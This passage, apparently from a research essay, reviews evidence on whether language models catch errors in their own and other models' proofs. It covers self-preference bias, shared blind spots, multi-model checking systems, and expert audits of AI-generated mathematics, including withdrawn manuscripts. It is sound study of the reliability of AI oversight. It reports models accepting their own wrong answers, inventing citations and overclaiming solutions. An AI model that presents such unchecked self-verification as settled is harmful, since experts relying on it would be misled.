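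If this is right, a model can overlook its own errors without being biased towards its own work. The errors in a finished solution are the ones the model's checks missed while it was writing, so a second round of the same kind of checking will find few of them. A different model may find some of them.

### Six models and 122,364 judgements

The clearest test of whether models overlook their own errors more than others' comes from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. They then had all six models check each of 20,394 wrong answers, so any acceptance was an error. Each check ran in a fresh context that didn't name the model that wrote the answer.

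They then fitted a statistical model that separates the three explanations:

log-odds of acceptance = checker's leniency + difficulty of the generator's errors + own-error effect

The last term applies only when the checker wrote the answer. Further terms allow for differences between datasets and questions. The own-error effect is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the answer is the checker's own. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The right-hand column of the table converts each ratio into the rate at which a checker would accept its own errors if it accepted 30% of comparable errors by other models.

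| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if 30% for others |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 50% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 58% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 70% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 79% |

All six effects are far too large to be due to chance. The statistical model already accounts for lenient checkers and subtle errors, so these AI models do seem to overlook their own errors more than other models' errors, at least on this task.

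Part of the effect is probably a general tendency of models to favour their own answers. In a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with a margin of error of about five points. No single model showed a significant difference on the odds scale after correction for multiple tests. It makes little difference to someone relying on the checker whether the model favours its errors in particular or all its answers.

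One reason for the agreement may be that models check an answer by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues noticed that checkers tend to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were given. Jin and colleagues tested the solving step alone by hiding 1,503 wrong answers and having the models that gave them answer the same questions again. The models corrected only 8% and gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in about three-quarters of cases. A checker that repeats its error will find that its new answer matches the old one. But Jin and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared blind spots and the style of the answers as possibilities.

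A model may also accept its own errors without favoring its own work, simply because it doesn't know the right answer. Its own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it can answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected the results of earlier self-preference studies for this difference. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference. Jin and colleagues' analysis includes a term for each pairing of checker and question, which should remove some of the problem but perhaps not all.

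*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The harmful preference, where a model favors its own wrong answer, persists mainly on tasks the model does badly. A model that has just failed to prove a conjecture is in that position when it judges its own proof, so the finding gives little reason to trust a model's preference for its own work on open problems.

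### From medical images to proofs

These effect sizes shouldn't be applied to proofs. The models were small and had at most 1,024 tokens per response, so they could reason only briefly before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. Medical images also seem unusually hard to check. The six models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average, and in a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

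A proof also gives the checker more to work with than a short answer does. The checker can test a claim with an example, or compare a step with the definitions it uses. Proof checking most resembles the case of images when the proof leaves out a step, because the checker then has to solve that part of the problem again, and if the same model wrote the proof, it may well supply the same bad argument.

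Models therefore seem likely to overlook errors in their own proofs somewhat more than errors in other models' proofs, as Dekoninck and colleagues' results also suggest, but the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would take a crossed experiment like the one with medical images, using invalid proofs that experts have marked, with current models as both writers and checkers. None of the studies of proofs discussed so far has done this.

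### Errors the model knows how to correct

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by showing models the same error in two places, with everything else identical. In one version, the user's message contains a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement is in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

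If *P*(own) and *P*(user) are the rates at which the model reaches the right answer in the two versions, then

blind spot = 1 − *P*(own) / *P*(user)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. Across 14 models without training in long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic mistakes to mistakes in multi-step solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

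A model that corrects the user's version knows enough to correct its own, so Tsui concludes that the model has the knowledge but nothing activates it. Two further experiments support this. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, although the word adds no mathematical information. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with errors and corrections, shrank it by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, so the model had mostly learned a habit of correcting itself.

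Models lack this habit because ordinary training examples are polished answers. In several widely used collections, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hmm". In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively.

The 64.5% finding is narrower than it seems, for three reasons. Tsui planted the errors, so they were the model's "own" only because they appeared in its reply. Reasoning models, which now do most of the serious mathematics, had a small or even negative blind spot. When models were shown errors they had actually made, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Nobody knows whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the remaining 90% or so, or had it and didn't use it.

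*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect. Models flagged their own faulty claims more often when the claims appeared to come from outside, and telling the models to distrust themselves helped less. The gains were again largest in standard models and small in those that already caught most errors. Each setting had only 30 cases, and the method requires someone to have already located the faulty claim, which is usually the hard part of checking a proof.

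When DeepSeek's generator wrote and assessed a proof in one answer, it approved flaws that a separate checker easily found. It may have failed to use knowledge it had. That can't explain the results from medical images, because there the checkers saw every answer in a new session, as outside material. Models thus seem to overlook their own errors for at least two reasons, one of which still applies in a new session.

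There is also some evidence that a model could recognise some of the errors in its long proofs if it looked at the faulty step alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* had 24 models write proofs in a very simple logical language and used a program to find the first real error in each. The models, even the leading ones, often rejected the same faulty inference when they saw it by itself. The effect may be weaker in research mathematics, because these proofs concern elementary logic, where a single step makes sense out of context.

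### The same mistake every time

Some errors stay hidden because the model makes them on every attempt. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's default answer to a question is wrong and 15 further random samples all give an equivalent answer. They tested models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors than of smaller models' errors.

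A common way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question many times and distrust the answer if it varies. This doesn't work for self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time for inconsistent errors and 46% of the time for self-consistent ones. Guessing would give 50%. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true worked better on self-consistent errors, scoring 63%, but this was still below its 76% on inconsistent errors.

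Most of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors seem to be specific to that model. The larger Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong. Some of this difference must reflect Llama's greater knowledge, and Llama may sometimes have made the same mistake on the other questions.

Tan and colleagues studied short factual answers, not proofs. Two complete proofs are rarely equivalent, so the nearest counterpart in proofs is a false lemma that appears in every attempt. A hundred new proofs of an open problem may all rely on it, and a laboratory may then treat the lemma as especially secure because so many attempts reached it. But the attempts all come from the same model, so they may share its errors.

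### How far training helps

Language models don't always overlook their own errors. On nearly all the problems in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude accurately judged a larger share of their own steps than they had written correctly. A checker that passed every step would have been right only about the correct steps, so these models did find some of their own errors.

Training can improve self-checking further. Chen and colleagues trained their small models to judge solutions using the models' own attempts at problems with known answers. At each stage, the model solved some problems, a program marked the answers, and the model then earned a reward for correctly judging which of its solutions were right. The models became better at checking themselves, and the largest used only about a quarter as many tokens as the version trained only for solving did on the same problems.

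But the training data leave out the cases that matter most on an open problem. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all the model's attempts were wrong, because such problems are usually too hard for the model and teach it little. This also removed the self-consistent errors. The model therefore learns to tell its good attempts from its bad ones on problems it can sometimes solve, but gets no practice at recognising that all its attempts have failed.

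## Do a fresh context, a second model or a different procedure catch what self-checking misses?

A checker may miss an error because it has read the reasoning that led to it, has the same gaps in its knowledge as the author, or never examines the faulty step closely. A fresh context hides the author's reasoning from the checker but leaves its knowledge unchanged. A second model may not have the same gaps as the author, though the two will have learned much of the same material. A different procedure changes which parts of the proof the checker examines and what it has to decide about them.

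### The author remembers, the referee doesn't

Rethlas, a system for research mathematics that Liu helped develop, runs an author and a referee in a loop. The author keeps its context between rounds, along with searchable notes on examples, counterexamples, failed approaches and earlier referee reports. It writes the proof as a paper-like file of lemmas that ends with the theorem in its original wording. Each version goes to a new referee, which sees only this file and the references. The referee lists critical errors, gaps and hints for repair, and the loop continues until a referee finds no errors or gaps.

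An author with no memory of its failed attempts would keep trying the same dead ends. But a referee that remembered the author's reasons for a step might accept the step even if those reasons were missing from the proof.

On one question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof when used alone, while Rethlas, running on the ordinary GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. The fresh referee's contribution to this result is unclear, because Rethlas also searches the literature, keeps notes and makes repeated attempts. But the referee does reject proofs by its own model. Three runs of Rethlas produced drafts for the matroid theorem that Danus later proved, and the referee rejected all of them.

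The algebraic groups proof also contained a mistake that a fresh context does not prevent. Rethlas must quote every outside theorem in full, and one theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. The author cited a survey article instead, but the survey's version leaves out the part that the proof uses. A referee has to compare the cited theorem with the step that relies on it to notice this, whether or not the referee has seen the author's reasoning.

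### Same session or new session

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compared same-session, fresh-context and different-model review, though not on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the texts in a total of 900 sessions.

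The table gives averages per session for the reviewers that did not see the original request, plus Claude's reviews in the session where it had written the text. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
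| Claude, same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Reviewing in a new session scored only 1.5 points higher than reviewing in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance. Even GPT-5.4's lead over the new session was not statistically significant. The only clear difference was that a second review in the same session did worse than a review in a new one.

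This is weak evidence against fresh contexts, because Claude planted the errors after writing the texts. The original conversation contained no reasoning in favour of the errors, and may even have contained the correct version, so starting a new session removed little that could mislead the checker. When a model makes an error in a real proof, the conversation usually contains the reasoning that led to it. The better evidence is still Tsui's experiment, in which models corrected far more errors in the user's message than in their own replies.

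### Different models, similar mistakes

Song also measured how much two reviews agree on the errors, by dividing the number of findings they share by the number that either of them made. The average overlap was 52.2% between two new sessions of Claude, 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new session and a same-session review by Claude overlapped by 59.9%, so removing the conversation hardly changed which errors Claude noticed. Changing the model had a larger effect, though the overlap with Gemini may be lower partly because Gemini found fewer errors.

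In the first run of each setup, one new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in that run were in English.

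The two models tended to find and miss the same errors. In that run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, whereas they would have shared about 24 if their results had been independent. Both missed 65. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because some errors are easier for any checker to find.

Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues that points the same way and covers a much larger set of models, over 350, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which makes checking one leading model with another less promising.

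The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to proofs, which can be wrong in countless ways and which the checker has to read as arguments instead of choosing an option. But the confidence formula shows how much such a figure matters. As before, suppose 5% of the candidate proofs are valid and 2% of the invalid ones have errors in the first model's blind spot. A proof must now pass every check by both models, however many checks each one runs.

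| Share of the first model's blind spot that the second model also never sees | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 60% | 81% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 2% (no more than for other invalid proofs) | 99% |

The second model is well worth having at 10%, but at 60% it removes less than half of the hidden errors, and about one accepted proof in five is still wrong. Tan and colleagues' result for Llama and Qwen on science questions is close to 10%, but nobody seems to have measured the corresponding share for invalid proofs.

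How a laboratory combines the verdicts also matters. Researchers at Nvidia found that mixed panels of judges rarely beat the best single judge. This is unsurprising if the panel votes or averages its scores, because two weaker judges can then overrule a stronger one on errors that only the stronger one detects. A second model is more useful if its objection alone stops a proof until someone has examined that objection. MiniMax's rule of taking the lowest of three scores has this effect, but it also rejects more correct proofs.

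### Errors that every attempt shares

Comparing several attempts cannot expose a mistake that all of them share. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this case using one model to both write and check the attempts. The model made ten attempts at each task, and the tasks came from office work, such as legal and banking questions and large spreadsheets.

On one set of tasks, all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on 917 facts or conclusions that the marking scheme required, and the shared answer was wrong in 34% of these cases. The attempts disagreed on another 775. At least one of the ten answers was right in 74% of those cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%.

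VeriHarness therefore divides the checking between two sessions of the same model. In one, the checker takes the points where the attempts disagree and tests the competing answers against the source files. In the other, it takes the points where they agree and looks for evidence that all of them are wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company's revenue, which some attempts put at 100 million and others at 120 million. All the attempts give the figure in dollars, but the source gives it in euros. A third session reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

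The challenger never overturned a point that all ten attempts had right, but it missed many errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of these, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error came in a later step. Zhang and colleagues write that the verifier "tends to stop where the rollouts stopped", where a rollout is one attempt. A checker of proofs could fail in the same way by recomputing a formula that every attempt gets right, without checking whether the formula applies to the case at hand.

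Telling the checker where to look made a measurable difference. The next table gives average scores over five sets of tasks. In the second row, the model had the same ten attempts, files and tools as VeriHarness, but only a general instruction to check and correct the attempts.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| General checking and correction | 50.7 | 53.1 |
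| VeriHarness without its written guides | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The guides are 18 short texts, some with scripts, on how to read each type of document and what tends to go wrong in it. Without them, VeriHarness was hardly better than general checking. So most of the advantage came from written lessons from past failures, and little came from dividing the work into sessions.

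The model could also write such guides from tasks it had failed. On new tasks, these guides added 11.0 points on one set and 5.7 on another, compared with having no guide. Guides it wrote for both sets include a warning that a recalculation matching all the attempts does not confirm them. However, the model learned this from marked failures, and there are none for an open problem until an expert finds the mistake. Office tasks also come with source files to check against, whereas a proof can be checked only against definitions, examples and the literature.

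### Twelve passes and one objection

The most striking case of a changed procedure in mathematics comes from the proof of a 1971 conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of cubic curves central to number theory. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) proved it in *On the Manin Constant* with a great deal of help from AI. Each elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a map onto it from a modular curve, which is another kind of curve. The Manin constant compares two natural ways of setting the scale on the elliptic curve, one of which comes from this map. Yuri Manin conjectured that the constant is always 1 or −1 for one distinguished curve in each family of related curves.

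Chi used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to run 12 separate checks of a draft that GPT-6 Astra had produced. (Liu's later notes also list a third system, Claude Fable 5.1.) None of the checks reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify, the propose-and-validate method of Nie and colleagues, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers. The claim affected three places in the draft. OSVerify suggested a repair for them, and the theorem still held.

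Twelve clean reports from two leading systems do not rule out an error in a proof. In one case, that many reports all missed an error, even though they came from new sessions and included some from a second company's model.

If each ordinary check had an independent 22% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it only 5% of the time. The actual chance per check was therefore probably less than about one in five. But 12 misses aren't enough to tell whether such checks would never have caught the error or whether a thirteenth or thirtieth would have.

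It is harder to say whether the procedure made the difference, because Liu changed the model along with it, and an older model can notice something that a newer one overlooks. After the repair, he ran OSVerify on GPT-6 Astra and it found nothing more, but running it on the flawed draft would have been the informative test. Chi and colleagues don't report how much computation either kind of check used.

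Liu, who co-authored both the proof and OSVerify, also selected this case for his notes as an example of what OSVerify can do. The notes describe a similar case, in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof in representation theory. OSVerify found a major error after a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a repair and three more clean reviews by OpenAI's tools, OSVerify found another major error. These successes don't show how often OSVerify finds nothing in a flawed paper. The controlled tests on research-level proofs, in which about 40% of the invalid proofs still passed, are a better guide to that.

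Earlier in the Manin project, the first AI agents to work on the conjecture announced that they had solved it. The human authors read the argument and found that it proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides the degree of the map. A checker that examines each step but never compares the result with the conjecture can pass such a proof, because every step may be correct.

### Six kinds of check

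An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, designed a system around failures like this one. QED is an open-source program that takes a research problem and runs language models as authors and checkers until a proof passes or the budget runs out. Before and during its development, the researchers tried leading models on research problems and recorded what went wrong:

- When the same model wrote and checked a proof, it often missed subtle flaws, even in separate calls that shared no context.
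- Models invented theorems, attributed results to the wrong source or cited papers that didn't contain the statement. A high percentage of the citations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had some such fault.
- Models sometimes proved a different statement from the one they were given, for example by adding an assumption or treating only a special case.
- Authors wrote out the easy parts at length and covered the hard ones with phrases such as "clearly".
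- Authors abandoned a plan at the first difficulty.
- A checker that had to look for everything at once missed important problems.

An and colleagues give no rates for most of these, so their account of same-model bias is an observation rather than a measurement. But it agrees with the evidence that models miss their own errors even when the errors are presented as text from an outside source.

QED's checkers see the problem and the proof but none of the author's reasoning. They work through six phases:

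1. Compare the theorem word by word with the original problem, and fail the proof if there is any discrepancy.
2. Check that it covers every part of the problem and contains a real argument.
3. Look up every citation. The source must exist and contain the exact statement, and the theorem's conditions must hold where the proof uses it.
4. Check the structure of the argument, which the author has to set out as a tree of subgoals. Nothing may be circular or left unresolved.
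5. Apply any extra rules that an expert has supplied.
6. Go through the proof step by step, recording each claim, its justification and what it depends on, and mark it as passed, failed or uncertain.

QED runs the last phase, which takes the most compute, only on proofs that have passed the others. The proof's author has to mark every difficult original step and write it out in full. The checker then rejects vague language in the marked steps and looks for difficult steps left unmarked. The marks show the checker where an error would matter most, which is information VeriHarness's challenger lacked.

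For harder problems, QED also has one agent plan the intermediate claims, another write the proof, and a third read the failed checks and decide whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again.

There is little evidence for the individual parts. An and colleagues tested them on two problems in probability by removing one part at a time. Without the third phase, an attempt relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. Without the marks, the author proved the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half. GPT-5.5 Pro, asked directly five times for each problem, never produced a complete proof. Removing the parts showed that each can catch the failure it was designed for, but two problems are too few to tell how often it does.

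### Seventeen out of seventeen

Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 research projects for which they knew of no published proof. QED solved five of them without human guidance, for about $50 to $1,000 each. The experts judged the proofs correct and original, and rated three as comparable to work in established specialist journals.

In the runs where GPT-5.5 did the checking, it examined 214 candidate proofs, which GPT-5.5 had also written. It accepted 17, and the experts agreed with all 17.

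None of QED's 17 acceptances was wrong, which is a good result, but the sample is small. If a fraction *q* of QED's acceptances were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 17 would be (1 − *q*)¹⁷, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.16. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 16% of QED's acceptances being wrong.

Even that upper limit assumes 17 independent cases. Four of the five solved projects used versions of GPT-5.5, and one of them, on fluid equations, accounts for ten of the 13 planned runs that An and colleagues list for solved projects. Proofs within a project use similar methods, so their errors may well be correlated. If there were as few as four independent cases, the upper limit would be 53%.

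The 197 rejected candidates make the result more impressive. If all of them were invalid and 2% had an error that the checker never detects, as in the earlier examples, QED would be expected to accept about four wrong proofs, with only a 2% chance of accepting none. It would have accepted more than 50 at GPT-5.5's rate of 26.7% in Kong and colleagues' benchmark. Many of QED's candidates were probably easier to reject than those in the benchmark, which kept only plausible ones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But no expert reviewed the rejected candidates, so some may have been valid. A checker can also avoid accepting wrong proofs by being very strict, and QED left 13 projects unsolved.

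The system did well with one model in both roles, but this doesn't rule out the same-model bias its designers complained of. Such a bias shows only in comparison with another model's proofs, and GPT-5.5 had written all 214 candidates. The sample is also too small to reliably detect a doubling of a very low error rate. Suppose that, under this procedure, GPT-5.5 would wrongly accept 0.2% of another model's invalid proofs and 0.4% of its own. It would still accept none of 197 invalid proofs of its own about 45% of the time.

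The first four phases probably also leave less room for the bias. Comparing two statements word by word, or finding a theorem in the paper that is supposed to contain it, depends little on whether the checker finds the argument convincing. Phase six is more exposed, because a false belief that produced a wrong step can still make that step look right when the same model checks it. Measuring how much that matters would require running the same six phases with another model on the same 214 candidates, and having experts review every proof on which the two models disagreed and a sample of those both rejected.

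## What happened when AI-checked proofs reached experts?

Experts agreed with all 17 proofs that QED accepted, an unusually good record. In other cases, experts found either that most accepted answers were wrong, or that every accepted proof contained a mistake but the theorem still held.

UQ, the 2025 study of unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, had one of the poorer records. Its designers had no answers to those questions, so they chose their checker by testing candidates on an exam with known answers. Of the exam answers that the most precise checker accepted, 40% were right. On the unsolved questions, people were able to examine accepted answers to 91 and confirmed ten, or 11%.

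This could have happened without the checker getting worse. On the exam, it accepted about 25% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. Right answers made up 13% of all exam answers. If they made up just under 3% on the unsolved questions, 11% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be right. The wrong answers may also have been harder to detect, and these figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Testing a checker on solved problems measures its error rates on those problems, but not the share of right answers the generator will produce on unsolved ones.

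### Ten lemmas with unpublished proofs

First Proof was a more direct test of research mathematics. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten lemmas, minor theorems that lead towards a larger result, from their current work. They had proved all ten but hadn't published the proofs. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers' account of the follow-up, they let anyone work on the problems for a week before releasing their solutions. They did not enforce any rules or grade the answers.

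These lemmas fall between contest problems and open problems. The organisers had proofs to compare the answers with, but in principle the models had nothing to look up.

The organisers had also run their own test of language models on the ten problems. The models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of the ninth turned out to exist already, which may have helped the models. An archived copy of one organiser's website also contained an outline of a proof of the first problem, but the models couldn't fill in the gaps.

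OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review. It had first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof.

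OpenAI's model was still in training during the test. It could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start, and OpenAI believes it solved at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT for verification and style. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts themselves.

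The result of five out of ten therefore doesn't measure how well a model can check its own work. People who choose which attempt to submit do part of the checking, and experts who ask for clarification show the model where its proof looks weak. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was "not as clean as we would like" for a controlled evaluation. The wrong proof of problem 2 is more useful evidence, because OpenAI believed it even with a second model and human experts involved in the project. However, not every proof went through every step, so it is unclear how many checks this one had passed.

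Members of the public also sent in proofs. Howlett calls most of the submissions "very convincing nonsense" and says experts began to question several credible-looking ones almost as soon as they could read them. He expected proper vetting to take days.

### Aletheia's six solutions

Google DeepMind's entry was Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a researcher states a problem in ordinary language, and Aletheia writes a solution, then repeatedly checks it and corrects the faults it finds. It can search the web to confirm that a theorem exists, which helps it avoid inventing one, and use outside software to check complicated expressions.

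A web search or a calculation gives the checker evidence from outside the model, but the rest of the argument still depends on the model's judgement.

Liu reports that a majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten problems. OpenAI's own estimate for its model, based on feedback from experts, is five. The organisers hadn't graded either set of solutions, so these figures don't show that Aletheia did better.

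A count of solved problems can also hide invalid proofs. Aletheia produced two answers to problem 7, and Sun examines both in a case study, treating one as invalid and the other as valid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has a well-hidden fatal error about multiplicity, the number of times something counts. The second relies on the first, so the same error invalidates both and the second proof adds no assurance.

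According to Sun, GPT-5.4 had difficulty refuting the faulty step because it had no explicit counterexample to use, and such examples are hard to find online. The proof also assumes that semisimple Lie groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully. This isn't true of all such groups, but specialists take it for granted in this setting. A checker could easily have objected to this assumption and rejected the invalid answer for the wrong reason.

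To see whether the checking agent could find the real error, Sun cut the answer down to its first proof and added the assumption explicitly. This fairly tested whether the agent could recognise the error, but the task was easier than checking a proof of an open problem, where nobody knows which half of the text to remove.

The organisers ran the second batch of First Proof from March to June 2026 as a formal benchmark, and this time they graded the answers. They accepted four systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Solutions to the problems from both batches later went into FirstProof-Eval, the research-level test set for OSVerify, where 59 of the 94 solutions are invalid. This shows that wrong proofs of research lemmas are easy to find, but it isn't a failure rate for any one system.

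### Seven hundred problems marked open

DeepMind also ran Aletheia on 700 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of these problems and labels each one, roughly, as open or solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, reports that the study addressed 13 problems. Aletheia found "seemingly novel" solutions to five of them without human help, and the study located solutions to the other eight in the existing literature.

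Other accounts give four new solutions instead of five. Liu says that Aletheia solved four open problems autonomously, and *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system for translating proofs into Lean, gives the same number. The counts may differ because "seemingly novel" is a provisional label. The count falls if someone finds an earlier solution or decides that a proof settles only part of the problem. The separate figure of 13 is the number of database entries the study could update.

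Thirteen out of 700 is just under 2%, but eight of the 13 were known results, and without them the figure falls to about 0.7%. Neither figure is a reliable success rate for Aletheia on open problems, because it is unclear how many of the 700 were really open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" in Bloom's database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had this label. Some of them may be very hard, while others may have had little attention since Erdős posed them.

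The fewer proofs an agent gets right, the more wrong ones its checker has to catch. Suppose an agent writes one proof for each of 700 problems and 13 are right. If its checker accepts every right proof and 26.7% of the wrong ones, the rate at which GPT-5.5 accepted plausible invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, experts will receive the 13 right proofs along with about 183 wrong ones. If the checker accepted only 1% of the wrong proofs, experts would still receive about seven of them. These are illustrations, not Aletheia's own figures.

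At least one of Aletheia's new solutions has had a much stricter check. In 1980, Erdős and Ronald Graham asked about infinite sums of the form

1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

where the whole numbers *a*ₙ grow at a double-exponential rate. Aletheia proved the main case, that such a sum must be irrational. A later paper extended the result, largely through work by people and AI together, and the *LeanMarathon* system then turned the paper's main theorems into formal proofs.

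Establishing that a solution is new is harder than establishing that it is correct. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, but one of these, problem 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls its problem the first Erdős problem that an AI system is recognised to have solved autonomously with no earlier solution known, and adds that this holds only as of the date of writing. Lean has checked the proof, so the remaining doubt is whether someone solved the problem earlier.

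### Four thousand problems, 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, after an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to about one problem, the model produced work that OpenAI thought worth releasing on roughly one problem in eleven. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists manuscripts on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central assumption about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and on a claim that more than five colours are needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours.

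OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computation as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and the company promised to add more. The rest were at various stages of checking, and OpenAI warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out. OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it released a Lean proof with each result in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

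Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three dealt with the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, in the special case of Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces.

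OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reports that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation (金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026)). Liu gives the same totals in November.

Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This counts only the problems that people had found and OpenAI had dealt with in the first days, so it isn't an error rate for the collection. The manuscripts also don't fail independently, because each family contains about two on average, and a single sign error accounts for all three withdrawals.

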